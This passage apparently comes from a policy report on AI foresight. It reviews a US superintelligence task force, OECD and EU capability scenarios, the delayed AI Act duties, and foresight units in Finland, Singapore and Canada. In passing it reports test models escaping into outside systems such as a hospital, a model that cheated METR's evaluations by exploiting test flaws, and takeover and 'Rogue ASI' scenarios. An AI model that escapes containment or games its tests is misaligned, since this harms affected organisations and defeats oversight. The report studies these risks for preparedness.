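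In early November the Justice Department launched a separate unit with a nearly identical name. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the unit's job is to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The unit's relationship to Clayton's force is unclear.

Neither the force nor the science advisers appear to have published a report by early December. The force was then a little over 50 days into its 120, so this is not evidence of failure. Outsiders were still trying to influence its aims. For example, Frances Townsend, who was George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, published an article titled *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (RealClearPolitics, 2026).

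### What a 120-day body can and cannot do

A short-lived task force is well suited to deciding who is responsible for what. Suppose an AI company discovers that a test model has entered a hospital's computers. The company may need to tell the FBI, the government's cybersecurity agency, the health department and the hospital itself. Someone in government has to take the call, warn other hospitals and decide whether to ask the company to shut the model down. Clayton's task force includes people senior enough to assign those jobs, and its deadline makes it harder for departments to argue about them indefinitely. A standing foresight unit with a dozen analysts could identify the problem but would have no authority to order a cabinet department to solve it.

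A temporary body cannot keep a forecast up to date. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow about 2.5-fold during the task force's 120 days. The AI Futures Project's November revision came within weeks of the task force's first meeting. The science advisers can take that revision into account, but after the task force closes, someone else will have to notice the next one and decide whether it changes anything.

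Scenarios need similar upkeep. When the British government compared its 2023 and 2026 sets, it found that AI had already passed the lower limit of the 2023 set. A team that disbands after one report can't make that comparison.

The loss of institutional memory could be worst for the new reporting system, which will become more useful after the task force has gone. Suppose companies report six incidents in the first quarter and 12 in the second. The danger may have doubled, or companies may have started reporting smaller incidents. An official who had run the system from the start could probably tell which, but a successor with only the totals could not. The first official would probably also remember near misses that nobody considered important at the time.

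Clayton's office closed its foresight group in 2025, so it is not an obvious place to keep this knowledge. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee might be a better one. Michael is a named member, and the committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January, 12 days before the task force's term ends. The task force could use the committee's forecasts and then hand over some of its unfinished work. However, the committee expires at the end of 2027 and deals with military AI, so it would be poorly suited to questions about hospitals or banks. Trump could also extend the task force, or use the remaining weeks to give a permanent agency the reporting system and a duty to update the risk report every six months.

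### Cooperation or regulation

The June order attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". In September, Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

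Cooperation has some advantages. Companies have most of the evidence about their newest models, and an agreement can take effect long before Congress could pass a law. People may also report mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment. American pilots, for example, can send confidential reports of safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and they usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly. An AI reporting system could offer companies similar protection. The task force's warning about what it "will not tolerate" might discourage reports if companies concluded that every report would get them into trouble.

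The aviation system works partly because pilots face penalties if they don't report an incident and the regulator finds out. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost an AI company $50 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of becoming public anyway. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident unless exposure would cost it more than $250 million. A morally binding accord adds little to the cost of exposure.

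The government has other ways to pressure companies. It can withhold contracts, and the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises. Ferguson might be able to use that power against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it, although nobody has tested this in court. The administration has also gone beyond persuasion at least once. By early July, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

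That action is one reason critics consider the policy ad hoc. The June order made early access voluntary, authorised no licensing, and gave developers little warning that the government might tell a company to withdraw access to a model. Pompilio directs readers to "AI Governance by Phone Call", an analysis of the order by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein.

The longer record also supports the charge. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order. More than 16 months later, the June order brought back some similar tasks. An agency that had started that work under Biden might have had to hire new people and start over.

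In the administration's defence, its approach has been more consistent than its announcements suggest. The Congressional Research Service finds that the June order broadly continues its policy of voluntary tests and partnerships with industry, and the September accord does the same. Flexibility is also useful when the technology changes every few months, since rules written around the models of early 2025 would already need revision. But flexibility works best when companies know in advance what would make the government act. A published threshold, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without help, would let officials respond quickly without surprising companies. The NSA's threshold is part of a classified process, so outside researchers may be unable to check whether it is sensible or officials apply it evenly.

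### Acting once the danger seems close

The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that governments will act on advanced AI once the danger seems near. In May the president worried that a voluntary review would hold the country back. Four months later he endorsed outside audits and checks during training, and by October the vice president and the treasury secretary belonged to a task force on the subject. These changes came even though the electoral calendar was the same and the rivalry with China was unresolved.

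Still, the government mostly reacted to what had already happened. The June order concerned AI systems that were becoming good at cyberattacks, and the accord followed incidents in which test models had entered outside systems. The action also required little of the government or the companies. Several of the companies that signed the accord already had safety teams and used outside evaluators, so it is hard to know how much they will do differently. The government would have given stronger evidence that it took the danger seriously if it had imposed costs on the industry or spent a large sum of its own money.

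Waiting for visible danger is reasonable if the warning comes early enough. The escaped test models may have been a fairly good warning, because they revealed a problem before it caused a disaster. But some preparations take much longer than others. The task force could agree on an emergency contact list in a week, whereas a new system for paying income support might take 18 months to build. If the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every three months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. If ministers waited until layoffs were obvious, the system would probably arrive too late for the first people who needed it.

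The months after the midterms should help show which explanation is right. If the White House acted mainly for electoral reasons, its interest will probably fade now that the vote is over. If officials were genuinely alarmed, the next budget request should include money for testing, and someone should still be in charge of the reporting system after 12 February.

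## AI scenarios from the OECD and for the European Union

A new president or minister can close a national foresight office, but no single election can end foresight work at the OECD. Its 38 mostly wealthy member countries share the cost of a permanent staff in Paris, and a minister who dislikes a report cannot dismiss the people who wrote it. Smaller members also get analysis they could not easily afford alone. However, the OECD depends on its members' money, the largest share of which comes from the United States, and it cannot require any government to use its work.

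### From lists to scenarios

By August 2024, members of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had described futures they hoped for and feared, and had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024). They then helped choose ten of each. The policy priorities in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* include clearer liability rules, "red lines" for AI and more investment in safety.

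Such a list gives a ministry little idea of how capable AI might be when a new law takes effect. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) addressed that question with four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, extended past trends and interviewed nine experts, eight from universities and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. No interviewee represented a leading AI company, so the group had little commercial interest in predicting fast progress but probably also knew less about unreleased models. The Expert Group reviewed the scenarios, and officials from nine countries contributed, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members.

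The paper describes AI using nine OECD indicators, from language to robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and in the Progress Stalls scenario they still do in 2030. The table shows four of the indicators, along with the longest software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030. The paper measures these tasks by how long they take a human expert.

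| Scenario | Language | Problem solving | Critical thinking | Physical manipulation | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Over a month |

The scenarios also differ in how much help AI needs. In Progress Stalls, people write detailed instructions and check the results. In Progress Continues, they set a general direction and limits, and in Progress Accelerates, AI can revise its own strategic goals. Eight variants cover uneven progress. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, systems do most office work well but robots still perform poorly, which would matter to a health ministry counting on robots to care for old people.

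The task lengths come from simple extrapolation. Hobbs and colleagues start with tasks of 137 minutes. In Progress Continues, they assume that this length doubles every seven months, so eight doublings take 56 months and give 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or 24 days. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time. They admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. At 30%, that scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034.

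These are 24-hour days. A person working eight hours a day would need about 73 working days, or more than three months, for the 24-day task and about six working days for the two-day task in Progress Slows.

The interviewed experts mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues therefore assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. Their scenarios describe only capabilities, so a government has to work out the effects on jobs or tax revenue itself, whereas the British scenarios include such effects.

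The publication is a working paper and, according to its first page, should not be reported as the OECD's official view. That status probably made it easier to include a superintelligence variant, because 38 governments did not have to endorse it. It also means no government has committed to preparing for any of the scenarios.

The paper still reached a wider audience. The OECD says it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by experts from many countries. Members of that report's writing team also advised on the OECD paper, and the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was one of the paper's nine interviewees. Agreement between the two publications is therefore not independent confirmation.

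### How the scenarios have aged

Some of the paper's assumptions were already out of date when it appeared on 3 February 2026. That month, the leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks, according to the METR measurements that the British government cites. Those tasks are about three times as long as the ones AI can complete in 2030 in the Progress Stalls scenario.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours), and the length of these tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. AI had therefore almost reached the mid-2030 level in Progress Slows. Even the path in Progress Accelerates, counting from October 2025, implies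 tasks of only about 9 hours for November 2026. If the recent pace held, AI would reach the 24-day level of Progress Continues around January 2028, more than two years earlier than in that scenario.

Most of the error came from using a seven-month doubling time for task length, the average for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, task length grows 3.3-fold in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months makes it grow tenfold.

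The 40-hour figure is approximate. METR (2026) found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January test set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often by exploiting flaws in the tests that its score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts. But even if the November figure were four times too high, AI would still be roughly on the paper's fastest path.

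Progress in mathematics has been just as quick. Hobbs and colleagues reported that in 2025 AI could solve 20% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a harder set of FrontierMath problems. In the Progress Slows scenario, AI in 2030 can reason about mathematics at the level of a researcher, and AI has already helped solve long-standing open problems.

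AI is less impressive at work that requires judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This fits the scenarios paper's warning that gains in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, may not carry over to other work. Governments can therefore keep all four scenarios, but they should update the starting point. AI progress could still stall in 2027, but at a much higher level than the scenarios paper describes.

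### What the European Commission does

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has a more established foresight system than many national governments. It published a Strategic Foresight Report every year from 2020 to 2025 except 2024, when its leadership was changing. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, supplies much of the analysis, scans for weak signals and trains officials. Since 2021, the Commission's guidance on impact assessments, the studies that normally accompany major proposals, has explained how to use foresight.

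Advanced AI has been a fairly small part of this work. The 2025 report on making Europe more resilient up to 2040 discussed AI alongside war, climate change and an ageing population. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 outlook on generative AI dealt mainly with effects that were already visible or expected soon.

The Commission's boldest claims about AI appeared outside its foresight reports. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a speech on the EU budget by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. She recalled that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission also suggested that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI.

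Negele and colleagues found no plan to match these expectations. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They concluded that EU institutions had limited knowledge of the most advanced AI and that existing strategies were too poorly connected to deal with AGI. They proposed that von der Leyen commission an AGI Preparedness Report on how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how institutions and societies could prepare for rapid change, and how Europe could help keep the world stable.

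Their model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi's name and von der Leyen's backing gave the report attention a think tank could not have won, and EU officials still cite it. But a year after publication, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, counted only about 11% of the report's 383 recommendations as fully implemented. An AGI report would therefore need someone with the job of acting on it. It would also need regular updates, because Draghi took about a year to write his report and AI changes a lot in that time.

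### Five futures and twenty options

One of the organisations behind that proposal, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has also written scenarios. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG used its own judgement and outside experts' comments to discard implausible or less relevant combinations and group the rest, a method similar to the one the Government Office for Science used in Britain. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings.

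CFG's *AI Preparedness* looks for policies that would help Europe in all five scenarios. Seven staff members scored more than forty ideas for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each, then voted for their favourites. CFG kept twenty, ranging from a single European capital market to a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva.

One option is for governments and EU institutions to hire more AI experts, at close to industry pay and without months of recruitment procedures. CFG cites a warning from the Netherlands, where a government advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page AI report that, according to CFG, does not mention large language models. The table shows how this option would fare in each of the five scenarios.

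| Scenario | What happens | What the experts could do | What could reduce their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and cheap open models spread | Help agencies choose and check AI products | Failing AI companies release staff whom governments could hire for less |
| Big AI | A few companies control the best systems | Judge suppliers' claims and contract terms | Experts may favour former or future employers |
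| Arms Race | The United States and China compete and neglect safety | Assess threats from foreign AI | Security clearance can take 6 to 18 months |
| Diplomacy | An accident or evidence of danger leads to international limits | Check that countries keep their promises | Foreign laboratories may refuse access |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Tell leaders whether a system is still under control | Leaders may have no legal power to act on the advice |

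The option does well in this test. A hundred experts at €250,000 each would cost €25 million a year, a tiny part of the EU's budget. In Plateau the EU would waste some of that money, but in every other scenario it would badly need people who understood the technology. The experts would also help officials notice which scenario was approaching and choose better policies for it.

### Good policy or merely safe policy

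Passing the test means less for some of the other options. The Commission has been trying to unify Europe's capital markets since 2015, long before governments were planning for AGI. Doing so may well be a good idea, but AI scenarios are little help in choosing a policy that is worth having in all of them. CFG counts ten of the twenty options as not specific to AI.

The test can also reject policies that matter enormously in one scenario. Suppose that the expert team is worth €2 billion in every scenario. An emergency unit with the legal power to disconnect dangerous AI systems costs €1 billion, achieves nothing in four scenarios and prevents €30 billion of damage in Takeoff. These are the net benefits, in billions of euros:

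| | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency unit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 29 |

A planner following the "works everywhere" rule would reject the emergency unit because it does not bring a benefit in every scenario. If the probability of Takeoff is *p*, the unit's average benefit is 30*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 3.3% and exceeds the expert team's when *p* is above 10%. Without probabilities, a planner could instead compare regrets, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one in each scenario. Choosing only the team would fall €27 billion short in Takeoff, while choosing only the unit would fall €3 billion short in each of the other scenarios. A planner who wanted to limit the worst regret would therefore choose the unit.

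CFG acknowledges that it favored politically feasible measures that are robust across scenarios. This is a sensible way to find measures a government can start right away. A fuller plan would also prepare the most valuable measure for each dangerous scenario, to be used if agreed warning signs appeared. For example, the EU could pass the law for the emergency unit and train its staff now, and hire more people only if AI began to automate its own development.

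Robustness also depends on which futures are included. CFG left out a future in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse. It did not consider such a future unlikely, but misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This choice favours defensive options, such as research on making open models harder to abuse. One of the futures CFG did include, Plateau, has progress levelling off by late 2026, but AI advanced very quickly that year.

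The scoring was also inconsistent in places. CFG rates one option, making European industries essential to AI companies, as "less relevant" in Takeoff but still includes it on the list. The summary and conclusion also differ on which six options are very urgent. The summary includes hiring experts, but the conclusion replaces this with simpler digital regulation, which has a lower urgency rating in its own entry.

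### The Digital Omnibus

Simpler regulation is the option the EU has pursued most visibly. CFG recommended clarifying the EU's digital laws and concentrating enforcement on the greatest risks. It named the Digital Omnibus, then a proposal, as a way to combine overlapping rules without removing important protections. The part of the Omnibus that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026.

That law also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Companies that sell AI for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control will have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025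 and are not affected by the delay.

The Commission's main reason was that the system was not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to save money, and estimated that its wider digital package would cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029. In September 2025, Draghi had called for a pause until the drawbacks of the high-risk rules were clearer.

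More than 120 civil society groups called the package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Critics replied to the Commission that late standards were a reason to finish them, and that people whom an algorithm unfairly rejected for a job or loan would go without protection in the meantime. The delay also favours companies that had not prepared over those that had. Its effects may last, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore escape duties that would have applied under the original date.

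The delay would have quite different effects in CFG's five scenarios. In Plateau it does little harm, because AI changes slowly and better standards make the rules easier to follow. In Big AI, a few dominant suppliers get another 16 months to establish products that may remain exempt. In Arms Race it might ease American pressure on Europe, and in Diplomacy it could weaken Europe's claim to lead on safety. In Takeoff the duties might begin after AI has transformed the work they cover. Clearer rules may help in every scenario, as CFG argues, but postponing them relies on AI progressing more slowly.

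The Commission could have examined that bet before proposing the delay, but it issued a staff working document with the proposal instead of a full impact assessment, so it skipped the step where its own guidance brings in foresight. The standards problem was real, and a shorter delay might have been unavoidable. The Commission could at least use the extra time to check whether its list of high-risk uses will cover the systems on sale in December 2027. It drafted most of the list in 2021, before companies sold AI agents that could carry out a week's work.

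## Standing foresight bodies in Finland, Singapore and Canada

The European Commission could leave foresight out when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. A Finnish government would find that harder, because once in every four-year term it sends parliament a report on the future, and a permanent committee of MPs replies. Singapore and Canada have also kept foresight going for about three decades, but through units inside the government.

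| | Finland | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Committee for the Future | Centre for Strategic Futures | Policy Horizons Canada |
| Founded | 1993, permanent since 2000 | 2009, after scenario work that began earlier | 1996, under another name |
| Legal basis | Parliament's rules of procedure | No law of its own | No law of its own |
| Client | Parliament | Prime Minister's Office and ministries | The whole federal government |
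| Size | 17 MPs and a few staff | No separate public budget | Core budget of C$3.78 million in 2024 |
| Published work on AI | Mostly new technologies and jobs | Little on its national scenarios | Adoption, privacy, relationships and jobs |
| Traceable policy effect | A climate target that later became law | None that outsiders can confirm | None identified |

### Finland's Committee for the Future

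In the early 1990s Finland was in a deep recession after a banking crisis and the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union. MPs asked the government for a report on the country's long-term prospects, and in 1993 they set up a temporary committee to respond to the report. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000. Its members come from government and opposition parties, roughly in proportion to their seats.

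Parliament's own rules establish the committee, so a prime minister could not close it with a memo, as an American defense secretary closed the Office of Net Assessment. It has worked under eleven prime ministers. The present committee serves until the election due in April 2027, and the new parliament will then appoint another.

The Prime Minister's Office prepares each report on the future. The government chooses the subject, and the report usually covers the next 10 to 20 years. Parliament debates the report and passes it to the committee, which hears experts and writes a reply. Parliament then votes on the positions the committee proposes, and the government has to state in its annual report what it has done about them.

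Ministers therefore have to put their view of the future in writing, and MPs who may be ministers after the next election have to say what they would change. Jyrki Katainen, for example, served on the committee before he became prime minister in 2011. But under Finland's constitution, parliament cannot hold a vote of confidence on a government report. That probably makes ministers more willing to discuss uncomfortable futures, but it also lets them ignore the reply with little political risk.

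The clearest policy effect concerns climate change. In its 2009 report on the future, the government proposed cutting Finland's emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. This committed the government to a figure that Parliament wrote into the Climate Change Act of 2015, under a different prime minister. The report may not be the only cause, because European leaders endorsed a cut of 80–95% the month it came out.

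Most of the committee's work has no such result. It rarely handles bills, and the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio concluded in 2020 that its direct influence on policy was limited. The OECD reached a similar view of the wider system in *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* (2022), which it prepared with the Finnish finance ministry. Finnish officials told the OECD that the country produced plenty of foresight but had trouble connecting it to budgets and everyday decisions.

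The committee took an early interest in AI. In a study it published in 2018, Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi rated 100 emerging technologies by how much they might change 20 areas of life, such as transport and work. In 2021 the committee questioned a language model, GPT-3, about poverty, jobs and sustainable development, in what it described as the first such hearing in any parliament. The hearing showed MPs how fluent the technology had become, but GPT-3's answers were not evidence about those subjects. The government's own reports of 2017 and 2018 covered how work was changing. All of this work focused more on AI adoption and jobs than on AGI or loss of control.

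The four-year cycle is also slow for AI. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about 13 times between one government report and the next. The committee can commission studies at any time, so it could commission a short annual update between reports, but the government would not have to respond to it unless parliament extended the procedure to cover it.

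### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's defence ministry began using Shell's scenario methods in the 1980s. The government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995 and completed its first national scenarios in 1997. In 2009 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures to look for abrupt changes that scenarios built on familiar trends might miss. Since 2015 the centre has belonged to the Strategy Group, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates policy across ministries.

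The government writes a new set of national scenarios every few years. Officials identify the forces they expect to shape the country, test them in interviews and workshops, and write a few contrasting scenarios for ministries to use in their planning. Between sets, the centre scans for new issues and studies particular subjects in more depth. Several ministries also have futures teams, so someone in the transport or trade ministry is responsible for asking how a scenario would affect that ministry's plans.

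The centre also runs workshops with the Civil Service College, called FutureCraft, in which officials learn to scan for weak signals and build scenarios. Many of its staff are civil servants who stay for a few years and then move to other posts. The centre loses experience with each departure, but ministries gradually gain people who know how to use its work. This may protect the centre better than a law would, because some of the officials who would have to recommend closing it used to work there.

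#### One-party rule

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. The prime minister changed in 2004 and 2024, but each new leader had served in the outgoing leader's Cabinet and had no reason to treat its foresight office as the work of opponents. The centre has therefore never had to survive a transfer of power to an opposing party, as American offices failed to do in 1995 and 2025, so its survival is weak evidence that its design would work elsewhere.

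Long rule explains less about why Singapore's leaders wanted foresight in the first place. Many parties have held power for decades without building anything similar, and even a leader who is sure of staying in office can expect little credit for preparing. Singapore's vulnerability to distant shocks probably matters too. It imports more than 90% of its food and depends heavily on trade, so a shock abroad can become a domestic emergency within weeks. Finland's committee has lasted through many changes of coalition, so one-party rule is not necessary for a foresight body to survive.

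It may even make some foresight harder, because an office that works for the prime minister has to question assumptions that the governing party has held for 60 years. Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service who helped build the foresight system and has advised the centre, often speaks of "black elephants", problems that everyone can see and nobody wants to deal with. He has warned that governments tend to call such a problem unforeseeable once it has done its damage.

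Singapore's 1997 scenarios are the ones most likely to have influenced policy. One of them, "Hotel Singapore", described a country whose people treated it as a convenient place to stay and felt little attachment to it. The same year, the government began Singapore 21, a national consultation about belonging and shared values. The consultation fits the scenario in subject and timing, but ministers were already worried about emigration and might have held the consultation anyway. The government keeps most details of its national scenarios confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with later decisions.

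For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the scenarios treat AGI or loss of control. Singapore's most visible work on those dangers came from elsewhere in government. In 2025 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, including Americans and Chinese, who agreed on a set of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. One of its three areas was how to monitor advanced AI and intervene if it misbehaves. The Consensus does not explain what Singapore's ministries would do if control failed. Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy was mainly about adoption and skills.

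### Policy Horizons Canada

Canada's unit began in 1996 as the Policy Research Initiative. It worked inside the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and Cabinet. Its core task was research on emerging issues that cut across departments, according to the catalogue entry for its journal, *Horizons*. *The coolest government org you've never heard of* (Policy Options, 2017) reports that Stephen Harper's Conservative government renamed the unit Policy Horizons and moved it to the employment department, and that it later returned to the Privy Council Office before going back to the employment department.

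The unit has outlasted two changes of governing party, in 2006 and 2015. According to the article, many civil servants its author knew had never heard of the unit or thought Harper had closed it. This obscurity may have protected it from ministers looking for something to cut, but it also meant that few people would have noticed if it had closed.

Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us* describes a better-connected body, which reports to the employment minister through the employment department's top official. That official and a deputy secretary to the Cabinet co-chair the steering committee that oversees it. The other members include the heads of the finance, health and environment departments and of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. These officials would have to act on a warning about advanced AI. But the committee can follow the unit's work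 without using it in decisions, and no act of Parliament would stop a government from moving the unit again.

#### Small and partly temporary money

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, puts the unit's core budget at C$3.78 million. In recent years the department had added C$1.5 million of temporary money, 28% of the total, which it said it could not keep providing. Other organisations were transferring C$0.5 million to cover a third of the expected shortfall.

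Those contributions are a rare sign of demand, since departments seldom pay for work they consider useless. The Western Standard, a conservative news site, later reported that the budget had risen 6% to C$3.8 million. That budget included C$150,000 from the electronic intelligence agency and C$65,000 from a research council. Those two sums equal about 6% of the rest of the budget, so the increase may have consisted entirely of other agencies' money. A unit that depends on yearly contributions has to keep its contributors happy, which could make it more responsive or more cautious.

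Its host department, Employment and Social Development Canada, is shrinking as well. The department's *Question Period Note* on the government's spending review lists 5,313 positions to be eliminated, plus 98 executive ones, and savings of C$780.5 million a year by 2028–29. It is unclear how much of this will affect Policy Horizons. Closing the unit would provide less than 0.5% of the savings, but low cost did not protect the small American offices either.

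Aaron Wudrick of the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for lower taxes, had already called for closure in *The sun needs to set on Policy Horizons Canada* (Wudrick, 2018). He complained that a unit of about thirty people had posted no new publications for over a year, and argued that universities, think tanks and businesses already supply plenty of ideas. The complaint about output was fair if the website was up to date, but the argument about ideas is weaker for subjects like AI, where some of the evidence is secret and a think tank cannot order intelligence officials to attend its workshop.

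Staff have also met doubts inside the government. Peter Padbury, then the unit's chief futurist, told Policy Options that not everyone welcomed having deeply held policy assumptions challenged. Asked whether the work was useful, James Gilbert, the official in charge, said that senior policy committees received the studies and that the unit was helping to train younger civil servants. He gave no example in that reply of a decision the work had changed.

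#### Four scenarios without AGI

Policy Horizons Canada's *Policy Horizons work* lists AI Futures as one of four current subjects. The unit published its first results in February 2025. The unit's *Foresight on AI* (2025) set out ten "insights", including that AI might undermine the advertising that pays for the internet, and that data about children could affect them as adults. Another was that terrorists or criminals might gain abilities that only states used to have, and use them faster than the police could adapt.

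Parts of the report were out of date when it appeared. It described GPT-4 Turbo as the model currently considered the most powerful general-purpose AI, but OpenAI had released several stronger models since launching it in November 2023. A later instalment, Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), looked ahead to agents that carry out multi-step tasks around the clock.

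A year later, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) turned twenty insights into four scenarios, with some illustrations dated 2035. In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and software monitor people almost constantly. In "Wired for connection", people rely on AI agents as companions and let them manage friendships. In "Algorithms in the shadows", unreliable systems make mistakes that nobody will take responsibility for. In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI disrupts work, but most jobs are not fully automated, and some firms have to rehire people they dismissed.

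The unit tells much of this through comics and invented documents. In one comic, a woman with good credit cannot find a flat. Her landlord's AI has recorded her brother, who looks after her son while she works nights, as an unknown man, and has shared her score with other landlords. This story is easier to act on than most scenarios about superintelligence, because a housing official could check whether the law would let the woman see and correct her score.

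But none of the four scenarios includes AGI, mass unemployment, or people losing control of AI in the sense used in Britain's AI risk register. The nearest equivalents to loss of control are a phone that blocks a friend because its owner complained about her, and an assistant that trades a family's biometric data for a pizza coupon. An official who used only these scenarios would test policies against futures in which AI is everywhere and often behaves badly, but is never much more capable than the people using it.

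The four Canadian scenarios also make a poor set for a stress test because they could all happen together. A country could have constant surveillance, AI companions, unaccountable algorithms and disrupted workplaces in the same year. The retraining programme that passed in some of the British scenarios and failed in others would face much the same job market in at least three of the Canadian ones.

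Policy Horizons does not claim that its AI reports changed a law or budget. The reports offer no specific policy advice, and the unit does not publish commentary on government decisions, so any effect would be hard to trace.

### The AI national security workshop

Another part of the Canadian government had considered more extreme possibilities. In May 2023 the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory*, an internal document by its intelligence analysts, warned that AI was likely to make unexpected leaps in capability that would cause "moments of strategic surprise".

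On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank that has received federal money. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Participants were not allowed to attribute remarks to speakers. Staff from Policy Horizons, whose own scenarios left out the workshop's subject, led two of the discussion groups.

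*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers chose their scenarios. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. The organisers started with three critical uncertainties about AI in 2030: how capable it is (five levels), whether people can control it (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). From the 30 possible combinations, they selected five scenarios, favouring extreme ones because governments neglect them.

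| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls the best systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Hardly better than today's | Many companies | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI | Many companies and states | Accidents, arms races and people gradually losing influence |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more companies or states | War between them |
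| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, while none of Policy Horizons' four do. The workshop's organisers thought it unlikely that anyone could control such a system by 2030, but they included two scenarios in which someone does, since some companies and governments are counting on that outcome.

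They left out a world that stays at AGI because they thought it would be brief. They reasoned that once one system could do an expert's work, its owner could run many copies at high speed, and superintelligence would soon follow. That is plausible, but every copy needs chips and electricity, and a shortage of either could prolong the stage for years. A finance ministry would want to study that period because AI could replace most office workers then, without posing any of the stranger dangers in the last three scenarios.

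#### What the participants found missing

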